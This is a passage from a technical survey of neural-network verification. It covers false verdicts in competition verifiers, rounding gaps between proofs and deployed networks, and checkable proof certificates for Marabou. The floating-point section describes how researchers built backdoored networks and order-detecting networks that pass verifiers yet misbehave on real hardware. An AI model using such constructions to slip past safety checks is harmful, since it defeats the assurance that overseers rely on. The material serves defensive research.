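Zhou and colleagues sent their test cases to the library's developers, who fixed the bug, and both verifiers incorporated the fix. Rerunning the faulty version would not have exposed the error, because α,β-CROWN in its neuron-splitting mode repeated its false verdicts under all five random seeds the researchers tried.

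The cause of Marabou's errors is still unknown. Its developers suspect the way it interacts with part of Gurobi, a commercial optimiser that many verifiers use to solve hard subproblems.

The pooling bug is the more worrying of the two for anyone who relies on agreement between tools. On the instance in the table's first row, α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT gave the same result in both modes, but all four results came from one mistaken assumption. When two verifiers share a library, an error in what it computes can affect both, so the calculation for independent failures doesn't apply to them.

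The thirteen tools that Ladner and colleagues list as entrants in 2026 were less varied than their number suggests. The winner, α,β-CROWN, and SuperSimple, a deliberately basic verifier that came ninth, both build on auto_LiRPA. Bright reimplements the same published methods in separate code, which helps against programming errors like the pooling bug but not against errors in the methods themselves. Six of the thirteen can call the same solver, Gurobi. Developers at Stony Brook University wrote the runner-up, Vibecheck, as new code in two months with Anthropic's Claude Code. It is probably more independent than a tool built on a shared library, though the language model may have learned from the older verifiers' public code, including its mistakes.

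ACT, a verifier that came tenth, includes a check that needs neither a second tool nor a counterexample. The check runs the network on sample inputs and compares the results with the bounds ACT has computed. If a real value falls outside its bounds, the bounds are wrong, even if the property is true. A check like this might well have caught the pooling bug.

### Two sets of results for 2025

The 2025 competition included a version of SoundnessBench with 50 instances, each with a counterexample. α,β-CROWN, whose team had proposed the benchmark, found a counterexample for every instance. NeuralSAT reported "verified" on 12 instances and CORA on 18. According to the benchmark's description, any such answer probably indicates a bug.

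The organisers published two sets of results. These 30 answers earned 300 points in the first, which was scored with no tolerance, and lost 4,500 in the second, which was scored with a tolerance of one millionth. The organisers scored everything twice because, as Wu (2025) explained to participants in *Finalizing VNN-COMP'25 report*, some counterexamples violated the property on one machine but not on another, since different hardware rounds differently.

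| Tool | Wrong answers, no tolerance | Wrong answers, small tolerance |
|---|---|---|
| SobolBox | 55 | 437 |
| CORA | 2 | 20 |
| NNV | 0 | 19 |
| NeuralSAT | 5 | 17 |
| PyRAT | 0 | 2 |
| α,β-CROWN | 0 | 0 |
| nnenum | 0 | 0 |

These counts cover the main track and include reported violations that lacked a valid counterexample. SobolBox accounts for most of the results counted because it samples points instead of proving anything. Its documentation calls its "verified" answers "high-confidence but unsound".

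The first set of results is inconsistent. On the 50 instances of SoundnessBench, α,β-CROWN got credit for 50 counterexamples, while NeuralSAT got credit for verifying 12 of the same properties. The same thing happened on CIFAR-100, a benchmark of 200 image-recognition queries. NNV, from Vanderbilt University, got credit for verifying 190 and α,β-CROWN for refuting 29, so at least 19 queries counted as both verified and refuted. NNV came first on this benchmark with 1,900 points. With the small tolerance, it lost 150 points for each of 19 answers and came last with −1,140. To catch unsound tools, the benchmark's designers had left in some queries with known counterexamples, about 18% of the total, a safeguard that the vision-transformer benchmark lacked.

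On another benchmark, for object detection, NNV reported "verified" on 71 of 72 instances and α,β-CROWN on 61. No tool found a counterexample for any of these instances, so NNV came first in both sets of results. All 71 answers may be right, but the scores can't confirm this, and Marabou was in the same position two years earlier. NNV's developers also mention a method for larger networks that gives only probabilistic guarantees. The competition awards ten points for such an answer, the same as for a proof.

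According to Wu, the choice of tolerance only swapped fifth and sixth place. The ranking barely changed even though the number of wrong answers in the main track rose from 62 to 495, which is a reason not to treat a tool's rank as a measure of its soundness.

### Instances with known answers

Some benchmarks get their ground truth from mathematics instead of training. One is SAT ReLU, which has been part of the competition since at least 2025. Edoardo Manino of the University of Manchester generated 100 random Boolean formulas, half of them satisfiable, and turned each into a small network. One half of the network computes the formula, and the other half rejects inputs that aren't exactly 0 or 1. The network has a counterexample if and only if the formula is satisfiable, so the right answer is known in advance. In 2025 CORA and NeuralSAT got all 100 right, although both gave false verdicts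 on SoundnessBench. SAT ReLU networks have a single hidden layer and no pooling, so they leave most of a verifier's code untested.

*Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, covers the opposite case to SoundnessBench. It constructs instances analytically so that the networks are known to be robust without using a verifier. On these instances, "violated" is always wrong and "unknown" is always a missed proof. They can't expose a false "verified", so the two kinds of test complement each other. The instances revealed several problems with numerical tolerances and one implementation bug in popular verifiers.

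They also define a "Difficulty Profile", a set of measurable quantities that describe why an instance is hard, for example because the bounds are too loose or the search is too long. In tests of five leading verifiers, different instances strained different parts of the process. The profile is useful to developers because a result of "unknown" doesn't show which part needs work.

### The rules since 2026

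In 2026 the organisers rewrote the rules for checking counterexamples. Ladner and colleagues explain that a property that is true as written may become false if a tolerance relaxes its limits. One tool could then correctly prove the original property while another correctly refuted the relaxed one.

A counterexample must now lie exactly within the permitted inputs. The organisers run it with fixed versions of the software, and it counts against tools that reported "verified" only if the output breaks the property exactly. If the output misses breaking the property by no more than 0.0001, the tool that found the counterexample still gets its ten points, but no other tool loses any. For example, if a property requires a score above zero and the reference run gives 0.00005, a tool that reported "violated" and a tool that reported "verified" can both get full points. The organisers call the rule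 a compromise. It protects sound tools from penalties caused by rounding, but it lets some false "verified" answers through when the counterexample is borderline. An attacker can also exploit rounding deliberately.

The 2026 competition also included a new version of SoundnessBench, with 60 instances on two networks. Such benchmarks need regular updates because a planted counterexample is useful only while the attacks built into verifiers can't find it.

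A false "violated" is much easier to catch, because the organisers routinely check the counterexamples that tools submit. When a last-minute bug corrupted the counterexamples from Agate, a new verifier, this check rejected them and Agate finished last. Its developer has since fixed the bug. Tools that report "verified" still don't have to submit anything that the organisers could check in the same way. In 2025 Kaulen and colleagues named two possible changes. The organisers could score results against the known answer where there is one, so that planted counterexamples would count even if no tool finds them. As a longer-term goal, they could require a proof with every "verified".

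## Proofs about exact numbers and networks that run on rounded ones

A deployed neural network can violate a property even when the verifier has no bugs and its proof is correct. Most verifiers, like the one in the steering proof, treat the network as a function on exact real numbers. The deployed network rounds after almost every operation, usually in 32-bit floating point, which keeps about seven significant digits, so a theorem about the exact function may not hold for it.

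Rounded addition depends on order. In 32-bit arithmetic,

(100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 = 0

(100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 = 1

Near 100 million, neighbouring 32-bit floating-point numbers are 8 apart, so adding 1 changes nothing. In the second line the large numbers cancel first, so the 1 is kept. Every neuron adds up many products, and the order of the additions depends on the chip, the software library and sometimes the scheduling of the run. An ONNX file doesn't specify the order, as Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025) note in *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level*.

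The number of roundings matters too. *FloatLib* (George, Adkisson and Anandkumar, 2026) works through ax + b for a = 1 + 2⁻⁹, x = 1 − 2⁻⁹ and b = −1 in a 24-bit format. A chip that multiplies, rounds and then adds gets 0. A chip that does both steps in one operation and rounds once gets −2⁻¹⁸, which is the exact answer.

### The early attacks

Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, used these differences to attack MIPVerify, a complete verifier. They dimmed an image until the verifier only just reported it as robust, then searched nearby for a second image that the running network classified differently because of rounding. They found such pairs for several ways of computing the same layer in PyTorch, a common machine-learning library. Each had its own pattern of errors, so each needed its own search. They also showed that someone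 who chooses the network's weights can exploit rounding inside CROWN, an incomplete verifier, to make it give wrong results.

The attack on MIPVerify works only for images that the verifier barely accepts. In 2021, Zombori and colleagues went further and built networks with a backdoor. A trigger input activates the backdoor, although a complete verifier reports the network as robust, according to *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026).

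### Theoretical and practical soundness

*No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) distinguishes two guarantees that people had tended to conflate. A verifier has theoretical soundness if its bounds contain the output of the network computed in exact arithmetic, despite rounding in the verifier's calculations. It has practical soundness if its bounds contain the output of the deployed network, in an environment that may vary from run to run.

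Interval analysis is the standard way to get theoretical soundness. The verifier replaces each number with a lower and an upper limit, and always rounds the lower limit down and the upper limit up. If it cancels the large numbers first in the sum above, it gets the interval from 1 to 1, which contains the exact answer. But a deployed network that adds in the other order outputs 0, which is outside that interval. Had the verifier used the network's order, its limits after the first addition would have been 100,000,000 and 100,000,008, and its final interval, from 0 to 8, would have covered both results. Extra precision doesn't help, because a verifier that works in 64 bits gets exactly 1 in either order. Szász and colleagues prove that this problem applies to interval analysis and its variants in general.

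They then built networks that detect the order or precision of the arithmetic and change their behaviour accordingly. An invented example shows how little this takes. Let d be the sum above, computed inside the network, and let the final score be

s(x) − 1000 × (1 − d)

where s(x) is the score of an ordinary, robust network. In exact arithmetic d is 1 and the penalty vanishes, so a theoretically sound verifier can correctly prove the network robust. On a machine that adds from left to right, d is 0 and the score drops by 1,000 for every input. The attacker needs no special image, because the machine itself is the trigger. Szász and colleagues tried their attacks on several well-known verification methods, and every one was vulnerable.

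Many VNN-COMP tools aren't designed to be even theoretically sound. Murray lists α,β-CROWN, Marabou, NeuralSAT, nnenum, CORA and NNV among the verifiers that assume exact arithmetic in the network and in their own calculations. PyRAT rounds its intervals outward, which accounts for rounding errors in its own calculations but not in the network's.

Szász and colleagues argue that practical soundness is also significantly harder to verify, though they offer NP-hardness only as a hypothesis. The difficulty could come from the number of orders in which a neuron can add its inputs. There are 3 ways to add three numbers in pairs, but 34,459,425 ways to add ten, and a neuron may add hundreds. A verifier can't try them all. It can use an easily computed bound that holds for every order, but such a bound is loose, perhaps too loose to prove anything.

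This matters more when someone else supplied the network. A company that trained its own model has little reason to expect an order detector in it, but a regulator or customer who runs a verifier on somebody else's weights can't rule one out.

### Fixing the deployment arithmetic

The most direct response is to specify the precision, rounding and order of operations, and make the deployed software follow them. *TAO* (2025), which describes a protocol for checking neural-network computations, mentions libraries of reproducible operations and a training method that logs rounding decisions so that other graphics processors (GPUs) can replay them exactly. Both slow computation considerably and require considerable engineering work. *TAO*'s protocol avoids these drawbacks by accepting any result within a set tolerance for each operation.

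Murray ran into a small version of the problem with TensorFlow, another machine-learning library, which replaces the tiniest 32-bit numbers with zero and so breaks the rounding rules his theory assumes. To avoid this, he ran his models one operation at a time on a single processor thread, which is fine for an experiment but unattractive in a product.

Fixed arithmetic makes the deployed network a single function, which removes the variation that an order detector depends on. A proof about exact numbers still doesn't cover that function. The verifier has to model the prescribed arithmetic, or someone has to bound how far the rounded results can differ from the exact ones.

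### Proving a margin larger than the rounding error

A bound on the difference between the exact and rounded outputs would be enough if the winning class led by too much for that difference to change the network's answer. The best-developed version of this idea starts from a verifier with a machine-checked proof of its own correctness. *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* (2025), by Tobler and colleagues, describes such a verifier for fully connected networks, which they proved correct using a tool called Dafny. The program first computes, once per network, an upper limit L on how fast the winning class's lead over a rival can shrink as the input moves. It then certifies an input if the lead is greater than L × ε, where ε is the largest input change considered. The program calculates with exact fractions, so its own rounding is not a concern.

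The limit L is usually an overestimate, which makes this certifier conservative, but Murray found that this margin did not always cover the network's rounding errors. He found false certificates on all three image classifiers he tried, although only for tiny perturbations, with ε between about 4 × 10⁻⁸ and 2 × 10⁻⁶. At the usual ε, such as 0.3 for the handwritten digits of MNIST, his search found none among ordinary test images.

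Murray then altered the weights of the MNIST network, adding one million to every neuron in the last hidden layer and subtracting its effect in the output layer, much like the 100,000,000 in the sum above. The two changes practically cancel in exact arithmetic, but in 32-bit arithmetic they make the rounding errors about a million times larger. Accuracy fell only from 98.40% to 98.33%, and the certifier still approved 9,549 of 10,000 test images at the usual ε. For 24 of these, he found a nearby image that the running network classified differently. The same change produced 204 false certificates on Fashion MNIST, a set of clothing pictures, and 370 on CIFAR-10, a set of colour photographs. All three counts are minimums, since the search may have missed some.

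Murray's own certifier adds two terms to the test:

measured lead − L × ε − E₁ − E₂ > 0

E₁ bounds how far rounding can have moved the lead at the given input, and E₂ does the same for every input within ε. At any input within ε, the rounded lead is at least the exact lead minus E₂. The exact lead there is at least the exact lead at the given input minus L × ε, and the exact lead at the given input is at least the measured lead minus E₁. The argument has to go through exact arithmetic because no bound like L exists for the rounded network, where two almost identical inputs can round in different directions and give outputs a fixed step apart.

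As an invented example, suppose the lead is 1.7, L = 5 and ε = 0.3. The exact test passes because 1.7 is greater than Lε = 1.5. If E₁ is 0.1 and E₂ is 0.15, the new test fails by 0.05.

To find E₁ and E₂, the certifier goes through the network layer by layer. Each layer can magnify the deviation it receives and adds some rounding of its own, so

new deviation ≤ α × old deviation + β

where α is roughly the most that the layer can stretch its input and β covers the layer's own rounding. The certifier also checks that no number can overflow. Before deployment, an engineer can tighten the bounds by running the same network in 64 bits and measuring how far the 32-bit version strays. The table gives the percentage of test inputs certified.

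| Test set | Exact arithmetic assumed | 32-bit rounding allowed for | With 64-bit measurements |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 95.74 | 95.50 | 95.65 |
| Fashion MNIST | 83.65 | 82.16 | 82.98 |
| CIFAR-10 | 46.12 | 18.90 | 32.95 |
| HIGGS (particle physics) | 82.88 | 76.76 | 81.62 |
| EMNIST, 62 classes | 86.17 | 85.01 | 85.66 |
| EMNIST, 47 classes | 77.75 | 74.06 | 76.24 |

The drawbacks are modest except on CIFAR-10. A certificate takes 2 to 16 milliseconds on a laptop, after a one-off calculation that takes at most a few minutes per network. For the altered networks, the certifier issues no certificates at the usual ε, which is safe but unhelpful to their owners.

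Szász and colleagues wrote in 2025 that no leading verifier they knew of could guarantee the safety of deployed networks. Murray counts a few tools as sound for floating-point execution, including DeepPoly, part of the ERAN package, but accounting for rounding can greatly reduce the number of inputs they verify. On CIFAR-10, DeepPoly verified and correctly classified 41% of the images in exact arithmetic. The figure fell to 3% when Murray allowed for 32-bit rounding, even though his allowance was too small. The figure for his own certifier fell from 36% to 27.5%, for a somewhat larger set of perturbations.

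Murray's bound on each sum holds for any order of addition, so it deals with the order detector, although his machine-checked proof in Rocq covers only one order. The bound doesn't cover hardware that uses less precision than the certifier assumes, or GPU routines that merge several operations. At 16 bits the method certifies nothing, which is a serious gap because hardware accelerators often favour 16-bit and even 8-bit formats. Tobler and colleagues verified their program, but it assumes arithmetic that deployed networks don't use. Murray verified the theory for the arithmetic they do use, but his program is about 2,000 lines of unverified Python.

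### Integer and quantised networks

Jia and Rinard suggested quantised networks as another solution. Quantising a network means storing its numbers in a small fixed format, often as whole numbers with a common scale. Whole-number sums don't depend on order as long as nothing overflows. But suppose an 8-bit chip replaces anything above 127 with 127. Then (100 + 100) − 100 gives 27, while 100 + (100 − 100) gives 100. A verifier must therefore account for the chip's overflow rule as well as its rounding rule.

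Quantisation reduces precision without making verification easy. *The Complexity of Verifying Feedforward Neural Networks in Quantised Settings* (Alsmann, Lange and Sälzer, 2026) shows that the problem is NP-complete for a fixed format, just as it is in exact arithmetic. Anyone can check a proposed counterexample quickly, but no known method finds one quickly in every case. The problem is harder when the specification concerns individual bits and the network's exact weights are rounded to a separately chosen format. An earlier result showed that this version is PSPACE-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory.

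A proof about a network doesn't apply to a quantised copy, just as it doesn't apply to a retrained version, so a company that quantises a verified network to run on a phone has to verify the copy too.

### Verifying the code that runs

The remaining reply is to skip the idealised network and verify the program. General software verifiers for the C language already model floating-point arithmetic bit by bit, and they can find faults that exact reasoning hides. Manino and colleagues give the example of SoftSign, a function that some networks apply to each neuron's output:

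SoftSign(x) = x / (|x| + 1)

In exact arithmetic the function never decreases as x grows, but in 32-bit arithmetic it falls from 0.9375 at x = 15 to about 0.93749994 at roughly x = 15.000003, the next larger number tested.

The researchers assembled 912 pieces of neural-network code with known answers and gave each of eight software verifiers 15 minutes of processor time per piece. On average, the tools were right on 11%, wrong on 3%, and gave no verdict on the rest. CBMC had the most correct verdicts, 371, but also 121 wrong ones. ESBMC, which the researchers help to develop, had 162 correct and none wrong. Of the 225 wrong verdicts, 215 were false alarms. In the other 10 cases, PeSCo reported unsafe code as safe.

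Size is the main obstacle. The collection includes 331 problems on small networks from VNN-COMP, with hidden layers of 32 to 256 neurons. CBMC solved 80 of them and the other seven tools solved none. Progress has also been uneven. ESBMC's 2025 version got 231 of the 912 problems right and 10 wrong, and its 2026 version got 114 right and none wrong.

Even a successful proof depends on functions such as the exponential, which different C libraries round differently. Manino and colleagues supplied the verifiers with explicit code for these functions. This removed many of CBMC's and Pinaka's wrong verdicts, but it gave several tools more code than they could analyse. A proof about the C version also doesn't cover a GPU version of the same network.

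### Floating-point networks inside Lean

Since early 2026, users have been able to define a network and its rounding in the same theorem prover. *TorchLean* (George, Cruden and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that lets a user write a network once in Lean and then interpret it over exact numbers, intervals or a bit-level model of 32-bit arithmetic. George, Cruden and colleagues proved that each basic operation in the bit-level model gives the exact result, correctly rounded, as long as nothing overflows. This supplies the missing connection between exact and rounded networks, at least for programs that follow the model.

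Running the model is slow. One stage of training a small controller took about 0.015 seconds in ordinary Python and 1,212 seconds in the bit-level arithmetic, about 80,000 times as long. For a set of 30 robustness problems, George and colleagues therefore used Lean's fast built-in floating-point numbers, which Lean's kernel can't inspect. They call the 6 properties established this way "Lean-verified", but the rounding in that check is still part of the trusted base. They established 13 properties with an outside program that Lean didn't check.

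FloatLib, from a team with some of the same members, is meant to solve the speed problem. It contains several fast software routines for each arithmetic operation, with a Lean proof that every routine gives exactly the specified result for every input, including infinities and invalid values. The team also ran more than 102 million comparisons with an independent test suite and found no differences. The library is still slower in some cases than MPFR, a widely used unverified library, and it covers single operations, not whole networks.

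Neither project proves anything about GPU code, though TorchLean can run networks on a GPU. George and colleagues state what each GPU routine should compute and under which conditions, including the rounding mode and the order of additions. Where they have tested that a routine matches this description but have not proved it, they record the match as an assumption.

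## Certificates from the Marabou verifier and a checker proved correct

Rounding affects a verifier's own calculations as well as the network's, so it can also make the verifier miss a counterexample. A certificate guards against this and against ordinary bugs in the search. In *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production*, Isac, Barrett and colleagues (2022) added certificates to Marabou, the verifier used in the steering proof. They knew of no earlier network verifier that could produce certificates. Some of the same researchers have since written a checker for these certificates and proved it correct in a theorem prover.

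### A weighted sum that can't be true

Marabou's certificates are based on the Farkas lemma, a standard result about linear constraints. If no values satisfy a set of linear constraints, multiplying the constraints by suitable numbers and adding them gives a plainly false statement. For example, no numbers satisfy x + y ≥ 3, x ≤ 1 and y ≤ 1. Adding the last two gives x + y ≤ 2, which combined with the first gives 3 ≤ 2.

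Marabou writes the linear part of a query as equations and bounds:

A·v = 0, with l ≤ v ≤ u

Here v lists the variables, each row of A holds the coefficients of one equation, and l and u hold the lower and upper bounds. The certificate is a list of weights, one for each equation. Multiplying each equation by its weight and adding up the results gives a single equation:

c₁v₁ + c₂v₂ + … + cₙvₙ = 0

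The checker computes the largest value the left side can take, using the upper bound of each variable with a positive coefficient and the lower bound of each variable with a negative one. If this value is below zero, the equation can't hold, so the constraints have no solution.

The lemma guarantees that suitable weights exist whenever the constraints have no solution. Marabou gets the weights with little extra computation, because its solving method (the simplex algorithm) adds multiples of equations to one another, and Marabou only has to record the multiples. Checking the weights takes multiplication, addition and one comparison. *Incremental Certificate Learning for Hybrid Neural Network Verification* (2025) shows that the checking time grows only in proportion to the number of nonzero coefficients and the length of the numbers.

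### A certificate for a network with one hidden unit

Let a network take an input x between 0 and 1 and compute y = ReLU(2x − 1) − x, where ReLU(z) is the larger of z and 0. Can y be 0.5 or more? Marabou gives the unit's input and output their own names, b and f, and adds a variable a for the difference between them. The equations are:

- 2x − 1 − b = 0
- f − x − y = 0
- f − b − a = 0

(The constant −1 can be treated as a variable whose two bounds are equal.)

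The remaining condition, f = ReLU(b), isn't linear, so the Farkas lemma doesn't apply to it. Marabou therefore splits the query into two linear cases. If the unit is active, b is at least 0 and f = b, so a = 0. If it is inactive, b is at most 0 and f = 0.

In the active case, the equations combine to y − x = −1. But y is at least 0.5 and x is at most 1, so y − x is at least −0.5. In the inactive case, y + x = 0, but the bounds require y + x to be at least 0.5. Both cases are impossible, so y can't reach 0.5.

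The certificate stores this argument as a tree with one split and a list of weights at each leaf.

| Case | Weights for the three equations | Weighted sum | Largest possible value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active (a = 0) | 1, 1, −1 | x − y + a − 1 | −0.5 |
| Inactive (f = 0) | 0, 1, 0 | f − x − y | −0.5 |

Each weighted sum has to equal zero, but neither can rise above −0.5, so neither leaf has a solution. If the question were instead whether y can reach 0, which it does at x = 0 and at x = 1, no weights would pass at either leaf, so even a badly broken solver couldn't produce a valid certificate for the wrong answer.

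The split is included only to show the form of a certificate, since this question can be settled without a split. Because f = x + y, f must be at least 0.5. A unit with a positive output is active, so the inactive case is impossible.

Marabou avoids many splits with deductions of this kind. They depend on the ReLU itself, so a weighted sum of the equations generally can't justify them. The certificate instead stores each one as a lemma, which contains the weights that prove the starting bound (here f ≥ 0.5) and the name of the rule that derives the new bound from it. The checker accepts only rules from a fixed list.

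The certificate grows with the number of splits, as *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025) notes, so it can become enormous for a larger network. This may be unavoidable. As Isac and colleagues explained in 2022, a method that always gave certificates of manageable size would prove that two classes of problems, NP and coNP, are equal. Whether they are equal is a major open question, and the answer may well be no.

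### Certificates for 113 collision-avoidance queries

Isac and colleagues tested their method on ACAS Xu, a family of 45 small networks that advise aircraft on avoiding collisions. Checking four properties of each network gave 180 queries. Marabou found that 113 of these had no counterexample, and the certificates for them had more than 1.46 million leaves in total.

Producing the certificates slowed Marabou by 5.7% on average. Checking them took 66.5% less time on average than solving the queries. The 5.7% may understate the slowdown, because the researchers ran the experiments without the bound-tightening methods that couldn't yet produce proofs.

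The check failed at 77 leaves, or about one in 19,000. These leaves belonged to 16 of the 113 queries, and most of the 16 had only a few. The stored weights didn't lead to a contradiction, probably because of rounding inside Marabou. The researchers gave each failed leaf to cvc5, an SMT solver, which took under 20 seconds per leaf to confirm Marabou's verdict that it had no solution.

This suggests a sensible division of labour, in which a fast verifier handles most leaves and a slower, more precise solver handles the few with faulty weights. It also adds cvc5 to the trusted base for those leaves, unless cvc5 produces its own proof, which could replace the faulty weights.

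The checker was a weaker point because it used floating-point arithmetic and nobody had proved it correct. Isac and colleagues proposed trusting it because it was much simpler than Marabou and its arithmetic was more stable, since it didn't need division.

### What Imandra proves about the checker

Desmartin, Isac and colleagues (2025), in *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification in Imandra*, replaced this program with one they could prove correct. Imandra, one of the theorem provers to which Vehicle can export, is also a programming language, so the proof is about the program that runs rather than a separate model of it. The researchers considered it close to infeasible to verify Marabou itself, a large and complex library. Tobler and colleagues did prove a whole verifier correct, but it uses a much simpler method.

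The main theorem states that if the checker accepts a certificate for a query, no values satisfy the query's equations, bounds and ReLU conditions. The proof starts with the leaves. For the inactive case above, the checker builds this sum:

(f − x − y) + (0 − f) + (x − 0) + (y − 0.5) = −0.5

The first bracket is one of the equations, so any solution would make it zero. Each of the other brackets is the distance from a variable to one of its bounds, so no solution could make it negative. A solution would therefore make the total zero or more, but the variables cancel and leave −0.5, so no solution exists. The general version of this argument, with its lemmas, takes nearly 200 lines of Imandra.

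Trusting a Marabou certificate requires only half of the Farkas lemma. The other half, that suitable weights always exist, affects whether Marabou can write one.

For the splits, Desmartin and colleagues proved that any solution of a query is also a solution of one of its two branches. This holds only if the split belongs to a real ReLU unit, so the checker confirms that every split matches a ReLU in the query. Without this step, a faulty certificate could split on "f = 0 or f = b" for two unrelated variables and leave all other cases unexamined. Induction over the tree then extends the result from the leaves to the whole query.

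### Why the checker uses exact arithmetic

Every leaf comes down to the sign of one number, and rounding can change a sign. As an invented example, suppose the largest possible value at a leaf is

(100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 − 0.5

The exact result is 0.5, so the leaf doesn't prove a contradiction. In 32-bit arithmetic the 1 is lost to rounding and the result is −0.5, which a checker would accept as a contradiction. Imandra calculates with exact numbers of any length, so it doesn't make this mistake.

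However, Marabou's weights don't have to be exact. If rounding changed the first weight in the active case from 1 to 1.001, the sum would contain some leftover terms, but its maximum would be −0.499, still below zero. The exact checker would correctly accept this leaf, because any weights that give a negative maximum prove that there is no solution.

Desmartin and colleagues compared the two checkers on certificates smaller than 5 megabytes. One set came from a network that predicts collisions between two vehicles on curved paths, and the other from networks that steer a robot.

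| | Vehicle collisions | Robot navigation |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU units per network | 137 | 32 |
| Certificates checked | 276 | 180 |
| Average time for Marabou to solve the query | 5.40 s | 5.62 s |
| Average time for Marabou's own checker | 0.003 s | 0.03 s |
| Average time for the Imandra checker | 24.64 s | 26.72 s |

Both checkers accepted all 456 certificates. Imandra took roughly 8,000 times as long as the unverified checker on the first set and 900 times as long on the second. Comparing Imandra's time with the time needed to solve the query is probably more useful, since a certificate is only needed when there is a verdict to check. Imandra took less than five times as long as solving the query, which seems bearable for a check that a manufacturer runs once per release.

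The researchers suspect that most of the difference comes from exact arithmetic and from storing vectors as simple lists. Such lists make proofs easier but include every zero, and most of the entries are zeros. A better data structure could make the checker much faster.

A more serious limitation is that the proved checker doesn't cover the lemmas that Marabou derives from ReLU units. Desmartin and colleagues wrote Imandra code to check these lemmas but hadn't proved that code sound, so they switched the lemmas off in Marabou for the experiment. Marabou needs them to solve larger queries, so the proved checker can be used only for queries that Marabou can solve without them.

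### Removing lemmas that a proof doesn't use

The original certificates were also very large. In later tests on ACAS Xu, where each network has 300 ReLU units, the average certificate contained about 302,000 lists of weights. Marabou stored each lemma as soon as it found it, whether or not the finished proof needed it. It ran out of memory on 57 of the 180 queries, with 16 gigabytes available.

*Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (Isac, Refaeli and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for removing the unneeded lemmas during the search. The method starts from the weights at a finished leaf. The signs of the coefficients show which bounds the contradiction uses, and Marabou records which lemma produced each bound. The method keeps the lemmas that produced the bounds used, then checks their proofs in the same way for earlier lemmas they depend on. It can delete any other lemma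 once Marabou has finished with the part of the tree where that lemma applies.

A further step removes lemmas that a proof uses but doesn't need. Suppose the largest possible value at a leaf is −2, and one lemma lowered the upper bound of a variable with coefficient 1 from 1 to 0. Without the lemma, the largest value is −1, which is still a contradiction, so the lemma can be removed. The algorithm goes through the lemmas from the smallest contribution to the largest and drops as many as it can while preserving the contradiction.

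As printed, the algorithm also drops a lemma when doing so would raise the value to exactly zero, which isn't a contradiction. This mistake is unlikely to matter much in practice. The checker examines the shortened certificate, so a mistake in the shortening can make it reject a true result but not accept a false one.

These are the results for ACAS Xu. The first three columns of figures are averages over queries that every version solved.

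| Version of Marabou | Lists of weights | Solving time | Checking time | Queries solved | Ran out of memory | Ran out of time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 302,021 | 266 s | 66 s | 123 | 57 | 0 |
| Without unused lemmas | 59,231 | 300 s | 8.7 s | 151 | 0 | 29 |
| Also without spare lemmas | 52,890 | 295 s | 7.8 s | 148 | 11 | 21 |

Most of the gain comes from the first step, which also solved the most queries. A third version, which first drops the lemmas that depend on the most other lemmas, gave broadly similar certificate sizes. Across six benchmarks, the version the researchers rate best made certificates 37% to 82% smaller and cut checking time by 30% to 88%, but typically added 7% to 20% to the solving time.

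One ACAS Xu query still failed, either because its certificate did not pass the check or because Marabou ran out of memory. The 2022 tests had a similar outlier, and Isac and colleagues suspect that Marabou is numerically unstable on this query.

### Other activation functions and other verifiers

The tree of cases works for any function made of straight pieces. The 2025 tests by Isac and colleagues included a wine-classification network that also used max pooling, which outputs the largest of several inputs, and LeakyReLU, which has a small slope where ReLU is flat. Marabou produced certificates for most of the queries on this network, but removing lemmas shortened them by only 37% and slightly reduced the number of queries solved.

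Smooth functions such as tanh are harder to certify. No finite number of splits turns them into straight pieces, so verifiers approximate them, and Marabou doesn't yet produce proofs for these approximations. Its false verdicts on SoundnessBench all concerned tanh networks and vision transformers, which also contain smooth functions, so it can't yet produce the certificates that would expose those errors.

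Scale is another obstacle. *Marabou 2.0* (2024) notes that proof production works with only some of the verifier's features. The proof-producing version could reasonably handle only four VNN-COMP benchmarks, all of which Isac and colleagues included in their set of six.

Other teams are making different kinds of verifier produce proofs. NeuralSAT borrows its search method from SAT solvers and already records why each branch failed. Its developers wrote in *A DPLL(T) Framework for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (2023) that they could extend this record into proofs with little overhead. They have since published a paper on generating and checking such proofs.

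The strongest verifiers rely on bound propagation, and George and colleagues designed a Lean checker for it as part of TorchLean. An outside program calculates bounds for every operation in the network and writes them to a file. Lean recalculates each bound in order from the earlier ones and compares it with the one in the file. If the program split the problem into cases, Lean also checks that the cases cover every possibility and that the property holds in each. The checker first rounds all numbers to a fixed floating-point grid, whereas Imandra keeps them exact.

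Certificates may also make verifiers faster. The weights at a leaf show which splits the contradiction depends on. If the contradiction depends only on unit 7 being active and unit 12 being inactive, the verifier can skip every other branch with that combination. *PICID* (2025) uses proofs in this way. Developers who care mainly about speed might therefore build proof production into their tools.

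According to Ladner and colleagues, VNN-COMP still didn't require proofs in 2026, and Marabou wasn't among the entrants.

### What a valid certificate leaves uncovered

Desmartin and colleagues' theorem applies to a query already written as equations, bounds and ReLU conditions, but doesn't cover the program that reads the network file and writes those equations. Suppose the file in the worked example contained ReLU(3x − 1) − x, and the program misread the 3 as a 2. The real network outputs 1 at x = 1, which is above 0.5, yet the certificate would pass every check.

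Marabou also simplifies a query before it starts recording a proof. A bug in this step could change the query, and the certificate would then be a correct proof about the wrong equations. Sometimes the simplification settles the query by itself, and Marabou then gives a verdict with no certificate, as happened in experiments by Desmartin and colleagues.

The query can also be wrong. The reversed range from the steering example, 3.25 ≤ x ≤ −3.25, would have a valid, very short certificate because its bounds contradict each other. A certificate also cannot bridge the embedding gap between metres and network inputs.

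Desmartin and colleagues want to narrow this gap by extending their theorem to the original network query, and then to specifications written in Vehicle. The steering proof could then rely on a checked certificate instead of Marabou's unchecked answer.

Exact arithmetic in the checker doesn't account for rounding in the deployed network. Isac and colleagues acknowledge that network verifiers assume an ideal mathematical implementation. A certificate for such a network contains no bound on the rounding error and doesn't show which network file the car contains.

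## Wrong answers from SMT solvers and the proof formats that expose them

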